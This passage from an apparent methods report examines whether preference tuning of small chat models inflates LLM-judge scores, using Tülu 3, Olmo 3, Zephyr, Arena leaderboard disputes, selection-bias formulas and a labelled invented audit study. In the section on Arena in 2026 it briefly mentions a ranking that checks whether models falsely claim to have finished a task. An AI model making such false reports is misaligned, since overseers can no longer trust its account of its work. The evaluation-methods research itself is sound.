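*Olmo 3* later used the same approach for instruction following, with IFEval as the development test and IFBench as the unseen one. For the 7-billion-parameter chat model, IFEval rose from 81.7 after SFT to 85.8 at the end of training, and IFBench rose from 27.4 to 32.3. The gain on the unseen test was at least as large in points, so there is no sign that the IFEval gain was inflated. But DPO added only 0.3 points on IFEval and 1.9 on IFBench, and the reinforcement learning that followed added the rest.

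### Models that improved on both kinds of test

In several recent small models, judged and answer-key scores rose together. Geng and colleagues compared four sets of preference pairs by training the SFT-only version of Tülu 3 8B on each. One set was the original Tülu 3 data, in which GPT-4o scored the answers. The other three used no judge and treated a larger model's answer as better than a smaller one's.

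| Preference pairs | AlpacaEval 2 | MATH | GSM8K | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 12.2 | 31.2 | 76.0 | 66.1 | 71.3 |
| Tülu 3 data, scored by GPT-4o | 32.8 | 42.6 | 84.2 | 69.8 | 80.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 36.1 | 42.6 | 83.4 | 69.4 | 78.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 24.9 | 40.9 | 81.5 | 68.8 | 75.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 15.8 | 39.9 | 79.8 | 67.4 | 72.5 |

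With GPT-4o's feedback, the model gained 20.6 points on AlpacaEval 2, 11.4 on MATH and 9.1 on IFEval. The IFEval gain matters most for the objection about knowledge tests, because preference tuning is partly meant to improve instruction following. The model's score on HumanEval, a coding test, fell by 1.5 points, and its BIG-Bench Hard score did not change. Tülu 3's developers had used many of these tests during development, so the results are a less strict check than those from their unseen tests.

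In the third row, a small model gained even more on AlpacaEval 2 without AI feedback, so a large judged gain does not prove that a model learned the judge's preferences from its verdicts. Both kinds of pairs may have taught the model real skills, or a style that judges happen to like.

In the last row, pairs from the two smallest Qwen models raised MATH by 8.7 points but AlpacaEval 2 by only 3.6. GPT-4o's data raised AlpacaEval 2 by another 17 points, but MATH by less than 3 more. The Qwen pairs therefore produced most of the maths gain but only a small part of the judged gain, so the size of one gain is a poor guide to the size of the other.

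*Olmo 3* reports an even broader improvement. DPO raised its 7B chat model from 21.8 to 43.3 on AlpacaEval 2, from 65.1 to 79.6 on MATH, from 51.0 to 69.3 on BIG-Bench Hard and from 30.0 to 37.9 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Two of three coding tests fell by about a point. In the reinforcement learning that followed, MATH rose further to 87.3 while AlpacaEval 2 fell to 40.9, so a developer choosing by judged score would have picked the version that was weaker at maths.

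Olmo 3's developers note that scores on MATH and on AIME, a maths competition, increase with answer length, presumably because the model writes out more steps. When they limited the difference in length between chosen and rejected answers in their chat data, the model became more concise and its maths scores fell, yet in informal tests they almost always preferred the more concise version. Some of the longer model's extra accuracy came from writing more rather than from knowing more maths. An answer key protects against a judge's preference for longer answers, but finding out whether the model has learned anything also requires comparing answers of similar length.

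These results seem to conflict with SOS-Bench, where knowledge scores fell. UltraFeedback alone does not explain the difference. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) also trained an 8B Llama model with DPO on UltraFeedback, after SFT on the newer Tülu 3 data. MMLU-Pro rose from 28.1 to 28.4, BIG-Bench Hard from 38.6 to 39.9 and MATH from 12.1 to 18.8. The model gained about 0.9 points on average across five of the shared tests, weighted by size as in SOS-Bench, while Feuer and colleagues' Tulu version lost 1.0.

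The two studies used different versions of Llama, different SFT data and probably different training settings, any of which could have affected the results. DPO on UltraFeedback therefore does not always cause the small loss of knowledge seen in SOS-Bench. Djuhera and colleagues' main comparison has no judged benchmark, so it cannot show how much of a judged gain was real. Their Llama model's IFEval score fell slightly, from 72.5 to 71.6, but the score of a Qwen model trained on the same pairs rose from 68.1 to 75.7.

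The large gains in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 may also be harder to reproduce in the smallest models. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) trained OLMo 2 1B, which has an eighth as many parameters, on pairs of responses from stronger and weaker models. The prompts were ones that the model's developers had chosen for it. Across several pairings, the average GSM8K score rose by 0.5 points, the average MATH-500 score fell by 1.1, and the mean of four tests barely changed (−0.14). Without judged scores for the same models, it is unclear whether a judge would have rated them higher.

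### One starting model, six sets of preferences

A further experiment in *Olmo 3* shows most clearly how gains in judged scores can differ from gains on tests with answer keys. Its developers used DPO to train the same 7B SFT model on different preference data. The first data came from the previous generation, OLMo 2. The next came from an updated version of the UltraFeedback method, in which newer models wrote the answers and GPT-4.1 scored them. GPT-4.1 was also the judge on AlpacaEval 2.

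The updated data disappointed them, and they suspected that the newer models' answers were all so good that they differed little. They added answers from weak models, and later always used the lowest-scored answer as the rejected one. They also tried pairs made without a judge, in which they preferred Qwen3 32B's answer to Qwen3 0.6B's, and a mixture of these and the judged pairs.

The table shows gains over the starting model. The answer-key gain is the average over eight tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths, coding and instruction following.

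| Preference data | AlpacaEval 2 gain | Answer-key gain | Answer-key gain per judged point |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 data | +11.4 | +2.6 | 0.23 |
| Updated UltraFeedback method | +23.7 | +1.0 | 0.04 |
| The same, with weak models added | +20.6 | +2.4 | 0.12 |
| The same, with the worst answer rejected | +23.2 | +3.3 | 0.14 |
| Large model over small, no judge | +22.3 | +3.6 | 0.16 |
| Judged and unjudged pairs combined | +26.0 | +6.3 | 0.24 |

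The last column is not a retained share, because it still divides accuracy points by win-rate points. But it can be used to compare the rows. For dataset $k$, let $J_k$ and $A_k$ be the judged and answer-key gains in points, and $\sigma_J$ and $\sigma_A$ the standard deviations that would put them on a common scale. The retained share is $S_k=(A_k/\sigma_A)/(J_k/\sigma_J)$, so for two datasets

$$\frac{S_1}{S_2}=\frac{A_1/J_1}{A_2/J_2}.$$

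Every row uses the same tests, so the standard deviations cancel when comparing retained shares, even if the shares themselves are unknown. The retained share was between five and six times as large for the OLMo 2 data as for the updated UltraFeedback method. This ratio is imprecise because it depends on an answer-key gain of only 1.0. If the true gain were 2.0, the ratio would be about 2.7.

GPT-4.1's double role may have added to the updated method's gain on AlpacaEval 2, but it can't explain all of it, because the pairs made without a judge raised the score almost as much. Choosing weaker rejected answers then more than tripled the gain on tests with answer keys. The AlpacaEval 2 gain stayed about the same, so it did not reflect the improvement in the data.

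The model trained with the updated method scored 12 points higher on AlpacaEval 2, a judged benchmark, than the model trained on the older OLMo 2 data, but it scored lower on six of the eight answer-key tests. Its IFEval score fell from 83.2 before DPO to 80.8 after.

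## Human votes, public leaderboards and picking the best run

Answer keys cannot show whether people find a model's explanations clear, but votes can. Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at Berkeley and has since collected millions of votes. It later became LMArena, and its name is now simply Arena. Visitors vote between two anonymous models' answers to their own prompts, and a Bradley-Terry fit turns the votes into a score for each model. If one model leads another by $d$ points, its chance of winning a vote between them is

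$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}.$$

A lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of ten points only 51%.

The arena is a useful check on AI judges because its votes don't depend on how GPT-4 grades answers and its visitors keep bringing new prompts. A model that has learned only how to get high grades from GPT-4 should rank lower in the arena than it does under GPT-4's grading.

### Three Vicuna models on two leaderboards

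In *Preference Leakage*, Li and colleagues looked for this pattern among 41 models that appear on both the arena and AlpacaEval 2.0. They picked the Vicuna models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters, which were trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT. On average, these ranked 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, which GPT-4 Turbo judges, than with human voters. GPT-4 Turbo itself ranked 1.00 place higher. Li and colleagues conclude that preference leakage affects real leaderboards more than judges' preference for their own answers does.

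Three models are too few to support this. An average of 1.33 places is four places in total, and with three places the two figures would have been equal. Rankings also differ by chance. Dubois and colleagues put the rank correlation between length-controlled AlpacaEval and the arena at 0.98. The formula for a rank correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of models. With 41 models and a correlation of 0.98, the typical difference is still about 2.4 places. Three models picked at random would then average at least 1.33 places in one direction or the other about a third of the time.

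Vicuna is also a poor proxy for models like Zephyr, because it was trained by imitation. The comparison leaves out Tülu 2 DPO 70B, which is among the 41 models and whose developers tuned it on GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback. Li and colleagues acknowledge their narrow coverage and explain that developers seldom document which models they used to train others.

### What voters reward

Human voters share some of the AI judge's biases, so their votes aren't a fully sound audit of its scores. In the study by Gudibande and colleagues, crowdworkers and GPT-4 both overrated models that had copied ChatGPT's style. Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, reviewed 500 arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning answer contained a made-up quote from Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*.

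Surge AI has a commercial interest in this result, and 52% is hard to accept as a general rate. Feuer and colleagues found that the arena's ranking correlates at 0.65 or more with LiveBench and HELM, which would be unlikely if votes had so little to do with accuracy. But the example is plausible, since people often don't know the answers to the questions they ask.

Arena prompts are not a representative sample. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the arena limits prompts to 12,000 characters and attracts many software developers. One sample of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may overfit to the subjects and formats popular there.

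Human votes can therefore reveal inflation caused by tastes peculiar to AI judges, such as their stronger preference for Markdown, but not inflation caused by tastes that people share with the judges. This limit matters little if a score is meant to show which answers people like on a first reading, but it matters more if the score is meant to show which answers are correct, because a confident, well-organised mistake can mislead both voters and judges.

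### The Llama 4 Maverick dispute

In April 2025, Meta advertised an arena score for a version of Llama 4 Maverick that was tuned to voters' tastes and was not the version it had released. Its announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Llama 4*, gave a score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that this version ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the arena tested the released version, it ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. Surge AI says that the experimental version, when asked for the time, replied with bullet points, bold text and emojis instead of a simple answer.

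The arena's operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests and changed their rules. They said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

The ranks of second and 32nd belong to different models, so the drop between them does not measure score inflation. The drop may also look worse than it was, since The Decoder notes that score differences between models are often marginal. Voters did prefer the experimental version's answers, but without a second test of that version, nobody can say how much of its score reflected better answers. Maverick is also much larger than a small chat model. Still, the case shows that developers can tune a model to the judge even when people replace the AI judge.

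### How picking the best version inflates a score

Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 unreleased variants in the arena before it launched Llama 4. Developers who pick the version with the highest score can end up with an inflated score even if no version was trained on the judge's preferences.

Suppose a developer has $k$ equally good versions with the same true score $\mu$. Each measured score also contains random error with standard error $\sigma$. The version with the highest score is probably one whose error happened to be positive, so its score is too high on average:

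$$\mathbb{E}[\text{highest score}]=\mu+e_k\,\sigma$$

Here $e_k$ is the expected value of the largest of $k$ random draws from a standard normal distribution. The last column below gives the overrating on MT-Bench's ten-point scale for a standard error of 0.1.

| Versions compared, $k$ | $e_k$ | Overrating of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.15 |
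| 27 | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.22 |

The highest-scoring of ten equally good runs appears about 0.15 points better than it is. The first few extra runs add most of this bias, and going from ten runs to 50 adds only another 0.07 points.

Only errors that differ between versions affect the choice. If the benchmark's questions happen to be easy, every version scores higher and the same one wins. When the errors of any two versions have correlation $r$, $\sigma\sqrt{1-r}$ replaces $\sigma$. With $r=0.5$, the winner of ten versions is overrated by 0.11 instead of 0.15.

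Real versions also differ in quality and in how well they suit the judge. Let $\sigma_q$, $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ be the standard deviations, across versions, of real quality, the judge's bias and random error. If the three are independent and roughly normal, then

$$\text{winner's average lead}=e_k\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_b^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2},\qquad \text{real share of the lead}=\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_b^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}.$$

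Suppose there are ten versions, and quality, the judge's bias and luck each have a standard deviation of 0.1. The winner leads the average version by about 0.27, with better quality, the judge's bias and luck each contributing 0.09. Testing the winner again on new prompts with the same judge removes only the luck.

### The dispute over private testing

Singh and colleagues studied two million arena contests involving 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They identified unreleased models by asking the anonymous models who had made them, which is an approximate method. Besides Meta's 27 variants, they found ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. Developers could privately see the scores of all their variants, and the arena published a score only for a model the developer released.

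To see what a developer could gain from multiple entries, Singh and colleagues entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Arena replied that the identical model's two scores were within each other's margins of error. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes the higher score is exploiting this random error. The margins were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about ten, so the higher of two scores for the same model would be about six points too high on average.

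The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from testing many variants, but they put it at about 100 points with ten variants in one place and about 50 points with 20 in another. Arena put the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objects that the simulation mixes up choosing a variant that is truly better with choosing one that was lucky. It argues that only luck makes the score wrong, and that luck fades as new visitors vote.

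Arena's estimate of the effect of luck is more convincing. With 50 variants, an 11-point boost implies a standard error of about five points, which is reasonable for 3,000 votes. But in this argument, "truly better" means winning more votes. If a variant wins them with longer or livelier answers, new voters with the same tastes will confirm its score, and the bias will remain. Willison objects instead that hiding the other variants' scores encourages developers to game the ranking and withholds useful information about their models.

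Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Most of the paper's leading contributors disclose that they worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the arena. They call private testing an undisclosed policy, while Arena points to rules published a year earlier by LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site. Arena also promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier rules had left this unclear.

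Singh and colleagues also tested whether arena data helps a model on similar prompts. They ran the same amount of SFT on a seven-billion-parameter base model three times, with a different share of arena data each time. GPT-4o then compared each version's answers to the Arena-Hard prompts with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
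| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena rightly replied that this result is weak evidence about human votes, because an AI model did the judging. But it is directly relevant to small chat models graded by AI judges. The win rate more than doubled while knowledge stayed flat or fell slightly, as in the SOS-Bench comparison. The gain looks at least partly like reallocation, since the model practised on the kind of prompt the benchmark uses.

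### The arena in 2026

Arena has since changed its rules. The April 2026 version of its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* lets any developer test several variants privately. If the developer releases one of them, its score stays "preliminary" until enough new people have voted, which removes most of the benefit of picking a variant that scored well by luck. A developer who puts a model on the arena before its public release must also confirm that the two are identical, a rule that would have caught the Maverick substitution. But developers can still choose the variant that best suits voters' tastes, and the scores of the variants they withdraw remain private.

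The commercial stakes have also risen. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October. Arena earns some of its revenue from model developers that it also ranks. It has added a ranking for alignment, which covers, for example, whether models falsely claim to have finished a task.

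Small differences at the top of a leaderboard attract a lot of attention. In mid-November, two versions of Google's Gemini 4 led with 1526 and 1522 points, the finance site 金融界 reported in *AI大模型周榜* (2026). A four-point lead means winning 50.6% of votes between the two, and the site treated them as tied.

The arena is therefore no longer a low-stakes test for the largest companies, but it can still be one for a university group that has never trained on arena data or used arena scores to choose a model. The main difficulty for such a group is precision. If each version of a small model received 1,000 votes, the minimum for a ranking, the difference between their scores would have a 95% margin of error of about 30 points. The preference-tuned version would have to win about 54% of votes against the earlier one before the improvement could be distinguished from chance.

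### Choosing Zephyr's final version

Tunstall and colleagues chose Zephyr's training length by comparing the MT-Bench scores of nine versions, each trained for one to three epochs of SFT and then one to three epochs of DPO. The scores ranged from about 6.98 to 7.26. The highest-scoring version had one epoch of SFT and three of DPO, the same recipe as the released model.

The range of 0.28 gives a rough idea of how much luck could matter. Nine random draws from a normal distribution span about three standard deviations on average. If all nine versions were equally good, the standard error would therefore be about 0.09, and the winner would be overrated by about 0.14. If all the differences were real, the winner would not be overrated.

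The paper gives no standard error for MT-Bench, so we can't tell which of these cases applies. The differences were probably not all random, since longer DPO lowered the score when the model had trained for more than one epoch of SFT. The developers may also have tried settings they didn't report, which would increase $k$. The released model scored 7.34, higher than any of the nine, and the paper doesn't explain why. A new test of the chosen version would have removed most of the luck in the original choice, but if 7.34 was the best of several attempts, it could contain more luck.

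Luck can explain only a small part of the gain from DPO, because the rise from 6.64 to 7.34 is five times the 0.14 points estimated to come from luck among equally good versions. It could explain more of the 0.34-point difference between one and three epochs of DPO. But the AlpacaEval score also rose between those versions, from 86.07 to 90.60, or nearly three standard errors. Luck on MT-Bench would not have carried over to AlpacaEval, which has different prompts. Judge bias would have affected both scores, because GPT-4 graded both benchmarks and the three-epoch version had trained longest on GPT-4's preferences.

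## How to design a comparison that can detect inflation

Most doubts about Zephyr's gain in judge scores concern missing checks, such as answer-key scores from before DPO and grades from a second judge. These checks are hard to reconstruct later, so a developer who wants to know whether preference tuning improved a small model should write down the whole comparison before training starts.

### The claim and the three models

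Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, call clarifying the target the essential first step of an audit. They describe a panel on using NAEP to check state tests, which decided that any growth on NAEP should be enough to confirm a state's gains, partly because the tests differed in format. Koretz and Béguin object that the panel mistook the design of the state test for the target, because if children can do the maths in only one format, that limitation is part of what an audit should detect.

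"The model is more helpful" is too vague to check. "The model answers single questions in English more correctly and more usefully than before" is better, because answer keys can test the first half and people can test the second. The developer then needs three models:

- **Before.** This is the model after SFT, with its weights saved.
- **After.** This is the same model after preference tuning.
- **Imitation.** This is the "before" model with further SFT on the feedback model's own answers to the prompts in the preference data.

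The difference between "after" and "before" is the gain from tuning. The difference between "after" and "imitation" shows whether learning from preferences did more than copying the feedback model would have. All three models should answer the same prompts with the same settings and length limit.

Five runs each of "after" and "imitation" would be a reasonable minimum, since results can vary as much between runs as Zhou's did with Gemma. The main result should be each recipe's average over its five runs. If the developer wants to release one of the resulting models, they should choose it by a rule fixed in advance, using separate prompts, so that luck in the choice does not affect the final score.

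*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses two practices that also help here. The first is a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same model. If the "before" model seems to improve from one set to the other, the measurement is noisier than the developer thought. The second is deciding in advance how small a gain counts as none. A gain that is not statistically significant may still be large, so "no improvement" is a fair conclusion only if the whole confidence interval lies within that margin.

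### Four ways to grade the answers

The usual judge grades the answers with the benchmark's instructions, which gives the score the developer would normally publish. A second judge grades the same answers. It should be unrelated to the feedback model, the model that wrote the SFT data and the student's family, because leakage can pass through an intermediate model. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate AI-written reports, found that a judge from a different family, combined with checks against source documents, protected its scores from circularity. Chat prompts seldom come with source documents, so the second judge alone may give less protection.

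JudgeArena, a program by Lushtaku and colleagues, lets users change the judge with one setting and records the other settings, the software versions and every verdict. The researchers also compared judges with human votes on answers from 20 strong models. Gemma-4-31B reached 0.17 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. When the researchers re-annotated 200 prompts themselves, they reached only about 0.2. People disagree a lot about individual answers, so neither a judge nor a few voters can settle which answer to a single prompt is better.

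Two judges can also give nearly the same total while disagreeing on many prompts. When Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the total changed by only 0.18 points, but the outcome changed on 38.3% of prompts. About half as many outcomes changed when GPT-4.1 judged the answers again. Asking GPT-4.1 for a bare verdict, without the reasoning and its accompanying instructions, lowered the score by 4.09 points, mainly because ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of prompts. The developer should therefore fix the instructions in advance and report raw and length-controlled scores for both judges.

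Third, the comparison should include tests with answer keys, at least some of which nobody used while developing the recipe. For open questions with an exact answer, a judge that writes down its own answer before grading can replace the key.

The fourth check is a blind human comparison on a random subsample of the prompts. People see the "before" and "after" answers side by side, in random order, with time to look up facts. Both AI judges compare the same pairs. Each of the three results is then the share of pairs in which the grader chose the tuned model's answer, so they can be compared without converting them to standard deviations. Careless votes pull the human share towards 50%, which can look like inflation. A few control pairs, in which one answer contains a planted error, show how attentive the voters were.

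A published figure for a judge's agreement with people is a poor guide to how well it compares answers to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score answers to 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from prompts on which every answer was good or every answer was bad. When GPT-5 picked the best of four answers, it achieved 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have given over a random one.

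A before-and-after comparison depends on this weaker ability to rank answers to one prompt. Comparing the answers directly helps. It cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% in Landesberg's test of paired answers, but it also strengthens self-preference, which is another reason to use an unrelated judge.

Older validation results for the judge may not apply to the tuned model either. In *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained maths judges on answers from weaker models and tested them on answers from stronger ones. Accuracy fell for every judge and every training method. These judges were small specialised models, so the loss may be smaller for a frontier model, but a human comparison of the answers being evaluated is still the safest evidence.

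### Audit prompts for a chat benchmark

Self-monitoring assessments, which hide audit items in the main test, can work for chat benchmarks too. Koretz and Béguin cite a study of maths questions from an American graduate admissions test as evidence that a change of style matters. In that study, near copies of earlier questions were generally easier than questions with the same maths in a new style.

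To find predictable patterns, they suggest comparing several years' tests and reading test-preparation books. For preference tuning, the preference data is the closest equivalent to a preparation book. If the chosen answers are usually longer than the rejected ones and have more headings, the audit prompts should include questions where length and headings make an answer worse.

Each audit prompt belongs to a pair. It needs the same ability as the ordinary prompt, but the habit that usually wins does not help. Three examples:

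| Pattern it breaks | Ordinary prompt | Audit prompt | The audit answer passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answers win | Explain how to convert 250 ml of water and 250 ml of olive oil to grams. | I'm standing at the scales. How many grams is 250 ml of water? | it gives 250 grams in one line |
| Headings and lists win | We're out ten hours a day and have no garden. What should we consider before getting a dog? | We're out ten hours a day and have no garden. Write what I can say to my six-year-old at bedtime about why we can't get a dog. | it gives both reasons in plain speech, with no headings or lists |
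| Every question has a full answer | A train leaves at 14:00 and arrives 180 km away at 16:00. What was its average speed? | A train leaves at 14:00 and arrives 180 km away. What was its average speed? | it points out that the arrival time is missing and gives no speed |

The usual judge marks the answers to the ordinary prompts as acceptable or not. Written rules decide whether the audit answers pass, because a judge that rewards lists might also reward one in reply to a bedtime prompt. A program can apply the first rule, and blind readers can apply the other two. The ordinary prompts should also have written rules (for instance, that the answer must give the speed as 90 km/h), so that the developer can separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the prompt.

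Let $p_m$ be the share of ordinary prompts that model $m$ passes according to the judge, and $a_m$ the share of audit prompts it passes under the rule. As in the school version,

$$p_m-a_m=d+k_m,$$

where $d$ is how much harder the audit prompts and their rule are, and $k_m$ is the advantage the model gets from habits that work only on ordinary prompts or only with that judge. Reference models that never trained on AI feedback should have a $k$ near zero, so their average gap estimates $d$. Subtracting it leaves

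$$k_m=(p_m-a_m)-(p_{\text{ref}}-a_{\text{ref}}).$$

If the reference models pass 60% of the ordinary prompts and 45% of the audit prompts, the gap due to difficulty, $d$, is 15 points. A tuned model that passes 74% of the ordinary prompts and 43% of the audit prompts has a gap of 31 points. Subtracting $d$ leaves 16 points that are not due to difficulty.

A before-and-after comparison would also cancel the difficulty $d$ if $d$ were the same for both models. It may differ, because a weak model can fail nearly all the hard audit prompts and a slightly better one may start to pass them. Reference models of different strengths show how the gap normally changes with ability. The developer should match them to the tuned model on answer-key scores, since the tuned model's judged score may be inflated. Comparing against reference models also reveals habits that the "before" model had already learned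 from a teacher during SFT, which a before-and-after comparison would miss.

In schools, the equivalent is to try the items on pupils elsewhere, but Koretz and Béguin warn that this works only if the items' relative difficulty is the same in both places. For chat models, the best references are probably models tuned on human-written answers, since a base model may fail only because it keeps writing after it has answered.

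### Sample sizes and the interval for the retained share

If a model wins a share $w$ of $n$ independent prompts, the standard error of its win rate in percentage points is

$$\text{SE}=100\sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{n}}.$$

At a win rate of 50%, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points for AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and 2.2 for Arena-Hard's 500. Judging each pair in both orders removes some bias and noise, but the sample size for Arena-Hard is still 500, not 1,000.

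A gain involves two scores, so its error would be larger if the scores were independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each question instead, because two models tend to find the same questions hard. The standard error of the gain is then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{gain}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_0^2+\text{SE}_1^2-2r\,\text{SE}_0\,\text{SE}_1},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two models' results across prompts. With 500 prompts and win rates near 50%, the error is 3.2 points if $r=0$ and 2.2 if $r=0.5$. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that controlled experiments can detect differences several times smaller in this way.

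Related prompts make the error larger than the formula suggests. MT-Bench asks each question in two turns, and Arena-Hard v0.1 takes two prompts from each topic. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test. According to a 2026 study by Messing, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. The usual remedy is to resample whole groups of related prompts. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, handles grouped questions, sample sizes and corrections for testing many comparisons at once.

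For the retained share $S=A/J$, a good approximation when the judged gain is well above zero and the two errors are independent is

$$\text{SE}_S\approx\frac{1}{J}\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+S^2\,\text{SE}_J^2}.$$

Take a judged gain of 0.40 standard deviations and an audit gain of 0.10, each with a standard error of 0.05. The retained share is 0.25 and its standard error is $2.5\times\sqrt{0.0025+0.0625\times0.0025}=0.129$. The 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.5, so the data fit both no real gain and a gain that is half real. (Fieller's method, which avoids the approximation, gives 0.005 to 0.53.)

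Even this precision takes many prompts. If the comparison models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, an error of 0.05 is one percentage point. With scores near 50% and $r=0.5$, the difference between the two models has a standard deviation of about 50 points across prompts, so getting the error down to one point takes about $(50/1)^2=2{,}500$ prompts. The table holds the judged gain and its error fixed and varies only the audit size.

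| Audit prompts | Error of the audit gain | 95% interval for the retained share |
|---|---|---|
| 625 | 0.10 | −0.24 to 0.74 |
| 2,500 | 0.05 | 0.00 to 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 0.11 to 0.39 |
| 40,000 | 0.0125 | 0.16 to 0.34 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.19 to 0.31 |

The last row is still uncertain because of the error in the judged gain. Writing 10,000 audit prompts by hand is impractical, but existing tests with answer keys have that many questions. For handwritten prompts, the developer can sample several answers to each. In an example by Miller, in which difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. More answers can never cut it by more than two-thirds in this example, because the choice of questions also adds error. Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the sampling temperature (the setting for how random answers are),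 since this changes the model under test and can increase the error.

Adding prompts does not reduce the error caused by differences between training runs. If run scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of five runs has a standard error of 0.9 points from this source alone, however many prompts the test includes.

### An invented study, from data to verdict

Suppose a university group tunes a seven-billion-parameter model on preferences from a large commercial model, which is also the usual judge. The group claims that tuning makes answers to single English questions more correct and more useful. It decides in advance to count a change of less than 2 points in scores against the answer keys as no change. It trains five runs each of "after" and "imitation", and the intervals allow for variation between runs.

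| Measure | Before | After | Imitation | Gain from tuning (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, usual judge, 805 prompts | 30% | 46% | 45% | +16 (12 to 20) |
| Win rate, unrelated judge, same answers | 30% | 40% | 38% | +10 (6 to 14) |
| Answer keys, 10,000 questions | 52.0% | 53.0% | 53.5% | +1.0 (−0.2 to 2.2) |
| Gap between ordinary and audit prompts, 300 pairs | 15 | 31 | 24 | +16 (10 to 22) |

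On 400 of the prompts, the group also has graders choose between the "before" and "after" answers. The usual judge picks the tuned model's answer 67% of the time, the unrelated judge 61%, and people 56% (interval 51% to 61%).

The answer-key results give little support to the claim that more answers are correct. Across the group's comparison models, the standard deviation is 20 points for win rate and 10 for the answer keys, so the judged gain is 0.80 standard deviations and the answer-key gain is 0.10. The retained share is 0.13, with an interval of −0.03 to 0.28. The interval for the raw gain extends just past the 2-point margin, so the group can't conclude that accuracy stayed the same, only that any improvement was small.

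There is better evidence that the answers became more useful. People chose the tuned model 56% of the time, 6 points above an even split, while the usual judge chose it 67% of the time, 17 points above. The retained share, which is the human lead divided by the judge's, is therefore 0.35, with a wide interval of about 0.05 to 0.65. This is probably slightly too low, because people picked the sound answer in only 90% of the control pairs, as they would if a fifth of their votes were random and the rest correct. Correcting for this raises the human lead from 6 points to 7.5 and the retained share to 0.44.

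The unrelated judge's lead of 11 points lies between the other two. The usual judge's lead is 6 points larger, which looks like the result of leakage or another preference specific to that judge. The unrelated judge's lead is in turn about 3.5 points larger than people's after the correction. That difference could come from a preference that AI judges share, but with 400 comparisons it could also be chance.

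The reference models have a gap of 15 points at every level of ability in this range, so the "before" model has no excess and the tuned model has an excess of 16 points. Ten of those points come from the ordinary prompts, where the judge's pass rate rose from 60% to 74% but the pass rate under the written rule rose only from 55% to 59%. The other 6 come from the audit prompts, where the pass rate under the rule fell from 45% to 43% even though it rose on the ordinary ones. The failures show why: the tuned model answers the question about 250 ml of water correctly and then adds a section on the density of liquids.

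The group can report that tuning made the answers somewhat more useful to people, that any gain in accuracy was small, and that the usual judge's scores overstated the improvement. The results don't show that preferences were the best way to use the feedback model. Under the unrelated judge, "after" leads "imitation" by 2 points with an interval of −2 to 6, so copying the feedback model's answers may have worked just as well.

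Other results would have supported other conclusions:

| Usual judge | Unrelated judge | Blind human votes | Answer keys | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Up | Up | A real and fairly general improvement, if the audit gap has not grown |
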